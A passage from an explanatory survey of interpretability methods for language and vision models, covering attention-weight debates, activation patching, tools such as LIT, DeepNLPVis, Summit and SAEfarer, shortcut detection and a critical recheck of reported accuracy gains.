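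They also tested whether the weights carry useful information about the words. They forced a simple model that processes each word separately to use weights from elsewhere. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Task | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Original network's weights | Rival network's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
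| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, so they are not arbitrary, and the rival's weights did much worse on three of them. This is good evidence that ordinary training tends to put attention on informative words, but weaker evidence about what caused a particular prediction. The rival may have stored information about "waste" in the hidden state at "was", in which case a high weight on "was" would be right for the rival but useless to a model that receives only that word.

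Much of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes what the model did. They defend attention as one plausible explanation among several but warn against treating it as the one faithful account. All seven crowdworkers who tried Attention Flows thought the fine-tuned model's attention fitted the task better than the original model's, but they were judging plausibility rather than faithfulness.

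*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) concluded that developers who want to know which input words mattered have little reason to prefer attention over saliency methods, which exist for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested people's trust and reliance, using only tasks in which attention agreed with measured importance. They still concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation.

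### Changing the model instead of watching it

Both 2019 papers studied recurrent networks with one attention layer. Transformers have many layers and heads, and their vectors also mix information from different words, so the same reason for doubt applies. Researchers still use attention as partial evidence. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) highlights the sentences of a legal case that receive the most attention, then tests this explanation by removing them to see whether the prediction changes.

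*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names two methods that have become standard for transformers, relevance propagation and attention rollout. Relevance propagation traces the score of a class backwards through both the attention and the ordinary neurons. Attention rollout first averages each row of attention weights with a row that has a 1 for the token itself and 0s elsewhere, because part of a token's old vector passes to the next layer unchanged. The row for "barked" would become (0.05, 0.33, 0.62). Rollout then multiplies the grids of all the layers together, which accounts for the mixing of tokens across layers but still leaves out the values.

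Recent work more often intervenes in the model. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a transformer trained on a number theory problem. Input positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. The study then used activation patching, which replaces the activations at one position with those from another run and measures how much the output changes. Patching position 31 changed the output most, although that position received almost no attention, and position 11 was not in the top ten. The attention weights correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions mattered, but not which ones.

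In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether language models would use context better if they attended more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens before the softmax. Adding 2, their highest setting, to the score of "The" in the example would raise its weight from 0.09 to 0.42. In the models they checked, average attention to such tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent. Two of the four models showed no significant improvement, a third had small gains at short distances and losses at longer ones, and the fourth seemed to get worse, though only two runs support that result.

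This suggests that more attention to a token does not by itself make the token more useful. However, Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for tokens five places apart, and they applied the same change to every head, which could hide opposite effects in different heads. They also tested how well models pick out the right name from among four facts. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0 per cent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 per cent. Attention faded less over distance in OPT than in LLaMA, so this comparison fits the view that such fading predicts performance, although Dangal and Shakya count it as evidence against that view.

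Other studies switch off whole heads. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masks one head at a time and measures how much the model's error rises. In one model, masking most heads in layers 15 to 27 made almost no difference, while in Mistral the critical heads were concentrated in the first few layers. A display gives all these heads equal space, regardless of their effect on the error. Masking any group of heads might do damage, so *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) and *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) both use randomly chosen heads as a comparison.

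Switching off heads can mislead too. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would cause a failure. Setting a head's output to zero can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the damage may not reflect what the head usually does. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs only reduces this problem. Kadem and Zheng still consider intervention much better evidence than a picture, and see attention displays mainly as a source of hypotheses.

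### What a line can support

A picture of attention can show how a transformer distributes its attention, whether or not the attention weights explain its output. A thick line shows that one head gave a high weight to one position for one input. If the same pattern appears across many sentences, as with the next-token heads in AttentionViz, a user can describe how that head distributes its attention. Comparing two models can also show that fine-tuning changed the attention weights.

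A faint line doesn't show that a position had little effect on the output. The head probably took little from that position, unless the value vector there was large, but the same information may have reached the output through another head or an earlier layer. In the number-theory model, the line to the position with the largest effect would have been nearly invisible.

In the two sentences about the nurse and the doctor, a BertViz user can see that one GPT-2 head connects the pronouns to different nouns. To find out whether the head contributes to the bias, the user would have to mask it in many such sentences and check whether this changes the continuations more than masking random heads does. Vig hoped to let users modify attention in a later version.

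## How can one tool explain text classifiers of different designs?

BertViz needs attention weights and RNNVis needs a recurrent hidden state, so a developer who wants to compare BERT with an ordinary LSTM can't use either tool for both. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepNLPVis, a system meant for text classifiers of any design. It shows how much each word contributes to a prediction at each layer.

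The project began with a questionnaire for students in three language-processing groups at one university and developers at a large technology company. Of the 46 people who returned it, 38 gave complete answers. Almost nine in ten debugged their models by watching the training loss, and only 34.2 per cent (13 people) used tools made for understanding models, such as TensorBoard or BertViz. On average, they had tried five models in their latest project. Half found it hard to work out why a model mislabelled certain texts, and 78.9 per cent found current tools poor at exposing problems in the training data, such as wrong labels.

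These answers show a need for debugging tools more clearly than a need for one tool that covers every design. The five models could have been five versions of BERT, and only 36.8 per cent of the respondents worked with CNNs. Most of them (84.2 per cent) expressed interest in a unified tool, but that committed them to nothing. Their answers about what such a tool should show are more informative. More than 70 per cent wanted to understand how single texts and words affect the prediction, and 63.2 per cent wanted to follow a model from layer to layer. They seldom asked to see neurons or parts specific to one architecture. DeepNLPVis therefore shows words and layers, which all these models have, and leaves out neurons.

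### Editing the text and running the model again

Google researchers had already built a tool that accepts many kinds of model, LIT, described in *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020). LIT treats a model mainly as a function from texts to predictions. A developer writes a short wrapper that returns the predictions and lists the model's inputs and outputs. LIT uses these lists to choose which displays to open. Class probabilities are enough for a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the model mistakes each class for each other class. If the wrapper also returns attention weights or hidden vectors, LIT adds a display of the attention or a projection of the vectors.

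In one example, Tenney and colleagues loaded part of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative, and searched for the word "not". BERT classified all 56 matching sentences correctly. They picked a negative one, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", and in a salience map "not" and "ultimate" appeared to matter most. Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, while keeping "not" and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive.

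BERT didn't classify "not the worst" as negative, which suggests that it doesn't simply count "not" as a negative word. But one sentence can't show how BERT handles negation in general, and the edits don't show where in the network "not" and "worst" combine.

LIT can also compare groups of examples. Tenney and colleagues tested a model that matches pronouns to the people they refer to, using sentences about occupations in which fewer than a quarter of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was right for 83 per cent of male pronouns and 37.5 per cent of female ones. The comparison did not require access to the model's layers.

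A third example is less convincing. A model that summarizes news wrongly described a captain as "replaced" by a "former captain". LIT retrieved the 25 training examples with the most similar vectors, in which "captain" occurred 34 times and "former" 16 times. Tenney and colleagues took this as a sign that the training data had favoured the error. However, articles similar to one about a captain would contain the word "captain" whether or not they had caused the mistake.

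LIT could handle about 10,000 examples at once, and methods that use a model's internals needed extra code from the developer. The tool is now called the Learning Interpretability Tool and is maintained by PAIR, a group at Google. According to PAIR's website for the tool, *Learning Interpretability Tool*, LIT also accepts images and tables, and version 1.2 added salience maps for text-to-text large language models.

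### When the method favours one design

A tool that accepts any model may still not treat all models alike. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) used LIT to display the scores from four common salience methods for the same BERT prediction about a film review. One method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in between. A developer who suspected that the model relied on famous names would not know which method to trust.

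Bastings and colleagues tested which salience methods were right by inserting two invented tokens into copies of film reviews and letting the order of the tokens determine the label. A model trained on the original reviews and these copies correctly classified nearly all new reviews containing the tokens, while a model trained only on the originals got half of them right, no better than guessing. The first model must therefore have used the planted tokens, so a good salience method should rank them first and second. The table gives the average share of the planted tokens that each method ranked in the top two.

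| Salience method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by the word's vector | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Each method works well for one design and badly for the other. If a developer used the first method on both models, only the LSTM would appear to rely on the planted tokens, although BERT does too. The figures come from a single training run per model, but the differences are large.

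### Measuring information with noise

DeepNLPVis builds on a measure that Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed, in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, to avoid gradients' dependence on the scale of a layer's numbers. If a developer multiplies a layer's output by ten and divides the weights that receive it by ten, the predictions stay the same. But the gradients with respect to that output shrink to a tenth of their size, so the layer looks less important.

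Guan and colleagues add random noise to each word's vector instead, and ask how much noise a layer can tolerate. Their program looks for the noise levels σ₁ to σₙ, one for each of the n words, that minimize

loss = −(log σ₁ + … + log σₙ) + c · (average squared change in the hidden state) / (variance of the hidden state)

The first part rewards more noise, the second penalizes changes in the layer's hidden state, and the constant c sets the balance between them. Dividing by the variance cancels the effect of scale. In "It is very funny!", the program can add a lot of noise to "It" but only a little to "funny" before the hidden state changes. A low tolerance for noise means the layer has kept much of the word's information. Guan and colleagues use this tolerance to estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the word.

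Guan and colleagues first tried the measure on an LSTM that reverses sequences of letters, where they knew which letters the model needed at each step. The measure showed the reversed order clearly, more so than gradients did. They then compared four designs on film reviews. BERT, which was 93.23 per cent accurate, lost information about words such as "to" and "it" in its early layers but kept "charm" and "memorable" to the end. An LSTM that was 84.86 per cent accurate lost "memorable". A transformer trained from scratch was only 82.45 per cent accurate and kept a noisier selection of words than BERT, so they credit much of BERT's advantage to pre-training rather than architecture.

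The calculation assumes that the words in a sentence are independent, so the information in the sentence is the sum of the information in its words. This simplifies the calculation but ignores how words affect each other's meaning. For example, "not" has little meaning for a sentiment classifier without the word it negates.

### The headline about Google's shares

Guan's measure shows how much a word matters but not which class it favours. Li and colleagues add that direction. Their example is a headline that begins "Google IPO faces Playboy slip-up" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public). BERT misclassified this business headline as science and technology ("sci/tech").

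The user first chooses two classes to compare, and DeepNLPVis leaves out the rest:

s = business score / (business score + sci/tech score)

In a hypothetical example, if BERT gives the headline 0.32 for business, 0.48 for sci/tech and 0.20 for the other classes together, s is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.48) = 0.40. A value below 0.5 means BERT rates sci/tech as more likely than business.

DeepNLPVis then takes the vector for one word at one layer, adds noise to it many times, and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation. It averages the resulting scores and computes

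Δs = (average score with noise − s) / σₛ

where σₛ is the standard deviation of s. If σₛ is 0.4, three of the words might come out like this:

| Word with noise | Average score | Change | Δs | Class the word favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| google | 0.520 | +0.120 | +0.30 | sci/tech |
| ipo | 0.340 | −0.060 | −0.15 | business |
| the | 0.404 | +0.004 | +0.01 | neither |

Adding noise to "google" raises the business score, so the intact word must push the headline towards sci/tech. Adding noise to "ipo" has the opposite effect. The absolute value of Δs is the word's contribution. DeepNLPVis treats words with a Δs between −0.02 and +0.02 as irrelevant to both classes, and the user can change this margin.

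Li and colleagues chose the margin with the help of experts, who judged words like "ipo" and "spending" relevant and words like "time" and "can" irrelevant. This is a sensible way to get a readable display, but when a user later finds the coloured words reassuring, part of that agreement comes from how the margin was set.

The average can also hide an important word, because the noise is as likely to push the vector in one direction as in the opposite one. If the noise raises the score by 0.2 half of the time and lowers it by 0.2 the other half, Δs is zero even though the prediction depends on the word. A large Δs is therefore more informative than a small one. Guan and colleagues avoid this cancellation by squaring the changes, which removes the sign.

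In deeper layers, Δs also has the same weakness as an attention weight, because it measures the contribution of a position rather than of the word alone. The windows of a CNN always overlap in this way. A kernel that covers three words uses each word in three windows, and neighbouring words share two of them. DeepNLPVis adds noise to all the windows a word affects, which also disturbs its neighbours. Δs can be computed for every design, but it may not mean quite the same thing in each.

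### Phrases and links between distant words

To show how words combine, DeepNLPVis gives each word a context vector at every layer. The entries are estimates of how much information the word's current representation holds about each word of the original text. For the first three words of the headline, again with invented numbers, the context vectors could change as follows:

| Word | Layer 1 | Layer 6 |
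|---|---|---|
| google | (1, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.5, 0.1) |
| ipo | (0, 1, 0) | (0.6, 0.7, 0.1) |
| faces | (0, 0, 1) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) |

At layer 1, each word's context vector holds information only about that word, and every pair of vectors is 1.41 apart. By layer 6, the vectors for "google" and "ipo" contain information from each other and are 0.22 apart, while those for "ipo" and "faces" are still 1.07 apart. The program merges neighbouring words with similar context vectors, so "google ipo" becomes a phrase. It starts each layer from the previous layer's groups, which stops phrases from appearing and disappearing at random.

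Words that aren't neighbours can also affect each other, so DeepNLPVis estimates how much information passes from one such word at a given layer to another at the next. In one review, it draws a curve from "n't" to "good" because "good" turns negative at layer 6 after taking in the negation.

There are far too many such links to draw them all, so the program keeps the strongest 5 per cent, plus any that help explain a change in a word's colour or line width. The second rule makes the picture easier to follow, but the links it adds may seem to explain a change that many weaker links caused together.

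In the real headline, "google" favoured sci/tech from the first layers. At layer 2, the first of the text's two mentions of the company passed information to the second, which strengthened this tendency. The information reached BERT's classification token at layer 10. This account is plausible, and a user could test it in LIT by replacing "Google" with the name of a bank. If the model then classified the headline as business, the company's name would be the likely cause of the original classification.

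### From the whole corpus to one word

A news dataset can hold more than 100,000 texts, so the user needs a way to find this headline. DeepNLPVis opens with a confusion matrix. After the user selects two classes, a second display arranges their texts by the score s from bottom to top and by similarity from left to right, using a one-dimensional t-SNE projection. Hexagons show correct predictions, crosses show errors, and darker marks represent more texts. The vertical axis has 16 stripes, each 0.0625 wide. The headline, with a score of 0.40, would be a cross in the seventh stripe from the bottom.

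Important words appear beside the stripes, in a size that depends on

importance = log(occurrences + 1) × average contribution

A word that occurs 99 times and contributes 0.1 on average has an importance of 0.46, while a word that occurs once and contributes 0.5 has an importance of 0.35. Using the logarithm of the count keeps very common words from dominating the ranking, but a rare word that determines a few predictions can still rank too low to be noticed.

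Another display divides the vocabulary at each layer into ten equal groups by contribution, with the strongest at the top. Buttons highlight the words that rise or fall most from layer to layer. The user can also open a word to see its contexts. For "like" in film reviews, BERT had four clusters of contexts at layer 8, including a negative one with phrases such as "feels like". By layer 11, a positive cluster had formed around phrases such as "if you like". The same displays would work for an LSTM or a CNN, so a user can compare designs.

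### Drawing a sentence as a storyline

DeepNLPVis displays a single text in the style of a storyline chart, which draws each character in a film as a line and brings lines together when characters meet. Here, each line is a word. It starts at the first layer and runs towards the last, ending early if the word stops mattering. A thicker line means a larger contribution, and colour shows the class the word favours. Lines for words in the same phrase run close together against a shaded background.

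The distance between two neighbouring lines should match the distance between their context vectors. If the program followed this rule strictly, nearly every line would wobble at every layer, and users would notice wobbles that mean little. The layout therefore minimizes a cost that also penalizes movement:

cost = 0.4 × [(change in height)² + 5 if the line moves at all] + 0.6 × (drawn distance − true distance)²

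The program adds this up over all words and layers. It never lets lines cross, because word order affects meaning. For example, "isn't he lovely" and "he isn't lovely" contain the same words but have different meanings.

Suppose one line stays at height 0, its neighbour was at height 2 in the last layer, and the true distance is now 1. Leaving the neighbour at 2 gives a penalty of 0.6 × 1² = 0.6, while moving it to the correct height gives 0.4 × (1² + 5) = 2.4. The neighbour therefore stays, and the lines are drawn at twice their true distance. If the neighbour starts at height 4 instead, staying gives a penalty of 0.6 × 3² = 5.4. Moving it to 2.2 gives the lowest penalty, 4.16, but the lines are still more than twice as far apart as they should be.

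For a single line at a single layer, these settings suppress any correction smaller than about 2.4 units. A bend is therefore worth investigating, but a word's context may have changed even if its line is straight.

### Finding faults in film reviews

Li and colleagues worked through their cases with two of the five experts they had interviewed about the design. The first expert examined BERT on SST-2, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with 67,349 training, 872 validation and 1,821 test texts. In the last two layers, emotional words like "absurd" and "charm" replaced neutral ones like "screen" as the largest contributors. This matched his expectation that the later layers adapt most to the task.

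The expert then used the storyline display to follow a negative review that first grants that a script may have been "the best the contest received", then calls the rejected entries "astronomically bad". In BERT, the first half was positive at layer 6 but turned negative at layer 7 after receiving information from the opening word "if", and the expert concluded that BERT had understood the structure of the sentence. An LSTM that received its word vectors from ELMo, a pre-trained recurrent language model, also classified the review correctly, but its storyline showed that it relied mostly on words like "reject" and "bad". The two storylines suggest that the models reached the same answer in different ways. A simple way to check this for BERT would have been to delete "if" and see whether the first half stayed positive.

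In the misclassified training texts, the expert found that "superficial" was strongly negative until the last layer, where it became positive. The cause seemed to be conflicting labels, since "a superficial way" was labeled positive and "the superficial way" negative. He corrected this conflict and a similar one involving "attal". This is the most secure finding of the case, because wrong labels are a fault in the data regardless of how they affect the model.

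The word "dvd" was more puzzling because BERT treated it as negative through all the layers, although it expresses no opinion. It occurred in 39 negative training texts and 14 positive ones, and in one misclassified positive review its influence reached the classification token at layer 10. The expert suspected a shortcut, a pattern that correlates with a label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. He deleted "dvd" from all 53 texts, removed "subconscious" for the same reason, and retrained the model. BERT then correctly classified eight texts it had previously got wrong, but these came from the training data he had just edited. Li and colleagues report no accuracy for this step alone.

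He had also noticed that words like "love" contributed little in the last two layers, despite occurring in 641 positive and 147 negative texts. To help BERT use them, he inserted an adapter, a small trainable module, into the last four layers and kept the original weights fixed. These words then contributed more, and accuracy rose from 93.23 to 93.92 per cent.

The second expert compared BERT with the ELMo-based LSTM, which classified 98.28 per cent of the training texts correctly but only 88.53 per cent of the test texts. The LSTM's most important positive word was "deceptively", which occurred in 35 positive training texts and one negative one. He blamed the lower test accuracy on shortcuts like this. They may have contributed, but any overfitted model is less accurate on new texts, and he did not count how many errors involved a shortcut. He then trained the LSTM to imitate BERT's output,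 a technique called knowledge distillation, and its test accuracy rose to 89.33 per cent.

### Does the model use the shortcut?

An uneven count such as 39 to 14 describes the data rather than the model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests the two separately. A language model proposes patterns in the texts, and a statistical test selects those associated with a particular label. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. If the classifier then gives the associated label a lower probability, it was relying on the pattern.

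Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns in the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pre-training, relied on six. The pattern most strongly associated with a label failed the test for both models, but the test had only 27 usable sentence pairs and could easily have missed an effect. A shortcut that misleads one classifier may therefore not affect another, and counting words in the training data can't show which classifiers are affected.

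On SST-2, BERT did not rely on any of the five patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test, all of them lists of words such as "great" or "awful". The rewritten review must keep its sentiment, so "great" has to be replaced with something equally favourable. The result therefore shows only that BERT doesn't need those exact words, and it may still use other opinion words.

The expert who found "dvd" had better evidence than a word count, because the storyline traced the word's influence inside the model. He could have settled the question more directly with the rewriting test, by replacing "dvd" with "film" in many reviews and seeing whether the predictions became more positive.

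Developers can also try to prevent shortcuts without finding them one by one. Invariant risk minimization trains a model to favour patterns that predict the label equally well in several different sets of data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method rejected several kinds of artificial shortcut, and extends the study to actors' names in text classification. However, the method needs sets in which the shortcut's link to the label differs. If "dvd" appears mostly in negative reviews in every set, it will look like a reliable sign of a bad review.

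### How many sentences the gains amount to

The adapter raised BERT's accuracy by 0.69 percentage points, and distillation raised the LSTM's by 0.80. Li and colleagues call these test accuracies, which would mean about 13 and 15 more of the 1,821 test sentences classified correctly.

The percentages don't fit a test set of that size, though. With 1,697 correct answers out of 1,821, accuracy is 93.19 per cent, and with 1,698 it is 93.25, so no model could score 93.23. The other three figures are impossible too. All four match the validation set of 872 sentences exactly:

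| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with adapter | 813 (93.23%) | 819 (93.92%) | 6 |
| ELMo-based LSTM with distillation | 772 (88.53%) | 779 (89.33%) | 7 |

The gains were therefore probably six and seven sentences. Developers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a model, and if the experts did so here, the scores after the changes may also be slightly too high.

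Whether six sentences could be luck depends on a number that the paper leaves out. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend McNemar's test for comparing two classifiers on the same texts. It uses only the sentences that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these is like a coin toss, as likely to favour the old model as the new one. A net gain of six could arise in many ways:

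| Only the new model is right | Only the old model is right | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 16 | 10 | 33% |

At the usual 5 per cent level, the adapter's gain would be significant only if the new model made no new mistakes. The gain from distillation could still be significant with one new mistake but not two. Anyone with both models' predictions could count these mistakes in a few minutes.

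Even the full test set would have been small for detecting either gain. Card and colleagues estimate that a test on 1,821 sentences has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of about 1.02 points over a model that is already 97.2 per cent accurate. Both gains are smaller than that, and less accurate models usually disagree on more sentences, which makes a small gain harder to detect.

Even a significant gain would be weak evidence that DeepNLPVis itself was useful. Adapters were a known way to improve BERT, and a developer who sees that BERT is more accurate than an LSTM can try distillation without looking inside either model. Adding the same adapter to other layers would have shown whether the display had identified the right one. The label conflicts are better evidence for the tool, because accuracy figures alone would not have led anyone to the word "superficial".

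### Long texts, many layers and other tasks

A storyline needs one line per word and one column per layer. This works for a 13-word film review in a 12-layer model, but Li and colleagues expect clutter with texts of hundreds or thousands of words and with models that have dozens of layers, like GPT-3. They suggest grouping similar layers and showing only representative words. That would help with a long positive review, but it could leave out a shortcut word that doesn't look representative.

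The calculation is also slow. DeepNLPVis has to estimate the information measures for every training text in advance, and again after each change to the model. Once the results are ready, the displays respond within a second.

DeepNLPVis handles some other tasks less well. It accepts pairs of sentences but can't distinguish links within a sentence from links between the two, and the links between them matter most when the task is to compare the sentences. Translation and summarization can count as classification if every possible next word is a class, but DeepNLPVis compares two classes at a time. A vocabulary of 30,000 words would give the user about 450 million pairs to choose from, compared with six for the four news categories, and no obvious pair to start with.

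The published cases are also limited to BERT and one LSTM, although the tool is meant to explain classifiers of any design. None covers a CNN, the design for which the measure needs its most awkward adjustment. Guan and colleagues did include a CNN, but they used the original measure, which does not give a direction or handle phrases.

For all these models, DeepNLPVis describes the information in a layer in terms of the input words and the classes. It can show that "google" pushed a headline towards sci/tech, but not whether the model represented the word as a company, a search engine or just a common word in technology news. SAEfarer, a tool from 2026, searches for such concepts among features learned from the model's activations.

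## What changes when the nodes are learned features instead of neurons?

Neurons make convenient graph nodes because every network has them and their activations are easy to record. But one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) recalls the best-known case, a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If this neuron had a thick edge to the class "taxi", the graph would be accurate but hard to read. A user who saw a cat's face on the way to "taxi" could not tell whether the classifier had learned something odd about taxis or whether the neuron also responded to cars. Clusters like those in CNNVis don't help, because a neuron that responds to two unrelated things brings both into its cluster.

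Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that is right, a concept usually corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and a readable graph needs these patterns as its nodes. Researchers call a pattern a feature if a person can read it as one concept.

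### Summit's graph of a whole class

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) still used neurons, or more exactly channels, as nodes, but drew a separate graph for each class of images. Its model was InceptionV1, which classifies ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes, far too many for CNNVis's matrix.

To choose the nodes, Summit runs each photograph of a class through the network and takes the largest value in each channel's activation map. An average would dilute a strong response to something small, such as a dog's ear in one corner. It then converts the values in each layer to shares that add up to 100 per cent, and records the channels with the largest shares, stopping before their total exceeds 3 per cent. If the four strongest channels have shares of 1.4, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4 per cent, Summit records the first three, since the fourth would bring the total to 3.3. A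 channel's importance for the class is the number of photographs for which Summit recorded it.

The edges also depend on the photographs. In a fully connected layer, one neuron's influence on another is its activation times the weight between them. In a convolutional layer, Summit applies the relevant part of the kernel to the earlier channel's map and takes the largest value of the result. For each photograph and each channel, it records the five earlier channels with the most influence. The strength of an edge is the number of photographs in which the earlier channel was among these five. Unlike a thick edge in CNNVis, a strong edge in Summit reflects the signals that images of the class produced. However, because Summit keeps only the largest values, it leaves out channels that suppress others. CNNVis would show this suppression with red lines.

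The resulting graph has a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand edges, far too many to draw. Summit reduces it with PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. PageRank gives a node a high score if it has strong links from other high-scoring nodes, and the "personalized" version Summit uses also favours channels that were important for the class. This takes about 30 seconds per class. Summit then draws the highest-scoring channels in each layer, up to 7.5 per cent of the layer's total score. Each node appears as a feature visualization of its channel, which the user can compare with real photographs.

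In the graph for tench, a fish, one channel seems to respond to hands holding a fish. The channels that influence it include ones for scales, fish and people. Anglers like to pose with their catch, which probably explains why the network associates people with tench. InceptionV1 classifies tench accurately, so the error rate would have given a developer no reason to look for this association. However, the graph can't show how much the prediction depends on the hands. To find out, a user would have to paint over them and run the network again, as with the red dot on the pizza.

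The graphs also differ in shape. In one late layer, the strawberry class has a few large channels and the drum class has many small ones. Hohman and colleagues infer that the layer already has specific detectors for strawberries but has to combine several detectors to recognize a drum. This is plausible, but the difference may also arise because photographs of drums are more varied.

Each node in Summit represents a channel, so the node is only as interpretable as that channel. According to Cammarata, researchers who first studied InceptionV1 found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer.

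### Rewriting neurons as features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) uses one in SAEfarer, a tool for examining text classifiers. The paper's main example is a version of BERT that sorts articles from the public AG News collection into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.

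At the layer they chose, BERT has 768 activation values for each token. The SAE has 6,144 features, eight times as many, but only eight of them can be active for any one token:

z = f(W₁ · x + b₁)

x′ = W₂ · z + b₂

Here x holds the 768 original values and z the 6,144 feature activations. The function f keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and x′ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the biases b₁ and b₂ to bring x′ as close to x as possible. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, the pattern of 768 values that the feature adds when it is active.

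A layer with two neurons shows why the limit on active features matters. Suppose an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A token with activations (3, 4) could be 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Both reconstruct these activations exactly, but an SAE limited to one active feature must use the third. If tokens like this one repeatedly appear in reports of match scores, the user sees one feature for match scores instead of two ambiguous neuron activations.

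With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), nobody has to list the concepts in advance. In the AG News classifier, Kerrigan and colleagues found features for the first number in a sports score, for two Nintendo consoles, for hostages and for emotions about the economy. The features come without labels, so a user has to work out what each one means from the tokens that activate it, and some have no clear meaning.

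### Ranking features by the classifier's errors

Reading through 6,144 features would take too long, so SAEfarer ranks them. It counts a text as activating a feature if at least one of the text's tokens does. It then makes a confusion matrix for each feature from the texts that activate that feature. The user chooses a predicted class and a true class, and SAEfarer ranks the features by the percentage of their texts that fall into that cell of the matrix. Either choice can also be "Any" or "Different". Choosing "Any" for one and "Different" for the other ranks features by their overall error rate.

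To look for concepts that go with errors like BERT's on the headline about Google's shares, a user would choose Sci/Tech as the predicted class and Business as the true one. With invented features and counts, the top of the table might look like this:

| Feature | Texts that activate it | Business texts predicted as Sci/Tech | Percentage | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicknames of companies | 4 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
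| Share prices of technology firms | 40 | 10 | 25% | 2 |
| Search engines | 200 | 30 | 15% | 3 |

The top-ranked feature accounts for only two errors, which could easily be a coincidence. The feature for search engines ranks last but occurs in 30 errors. A developer who wants to fix as many errors as possible should probably start with it. SAEfarer shows how often each feature is active and lets the user filter the table, so a careful user can discount the rarest features.

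The counts also treat weak activations like strong ones. One feature's strongest activations were all on texts about the Space Shuttle. Its weaker activations included texts with the verb "shuttled" and a warship called Enterprise, and each counts as much in the confusion matrix as a text about a shuttle launch. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to high activations.

They also acknowledge that the rankings show only correlation. In the example, the feature for search engines might be active in the misclassified texts without affecting the prediction. To find out, a developer would have to switch the feature off, run the rest of BERT on the altered activations and see whether the predicted label changed.

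Five PhD students who worked on interpretability and already knew about SAEs tried SAEfarer in two-hour video calls. Each had a tutorial and some practice questions, then explored the AG News classifier for 30 minutes. They found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good" on a standard scale.

The students complained that SAEfarer showed only a few words around each activating token. When a feature had a high error rate, they sometimes couldn't tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article was mislabeled. Copying a snippet into the box for testing a feature could change the activations, because the feature had also depended on words outside the snippet. Several students doubted the SAEs themselves, since some features had no clear meaning or did not respond to test sentences as expected. One said the tool "will be limited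 by the quality of the SAEs", and Kerrigan and colleagues agree that their SAEs could be better. Five participants are too few to measure how much the tool helps, a common limitation in this field, but these problems were in the features and didn't depend on the number of users.

### Looking up a concept

Neuronpedia is a public website for browsing the features of open language models. A feature's page lists texts that activate it, with each token's activation, and a short description written by a language model. Visitors can enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature, and can strengthen the feature to see how the model's output changes. The site also supplies data to other tools, and it now hosts demonstrations of other methods. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) links to one for a method that reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers.

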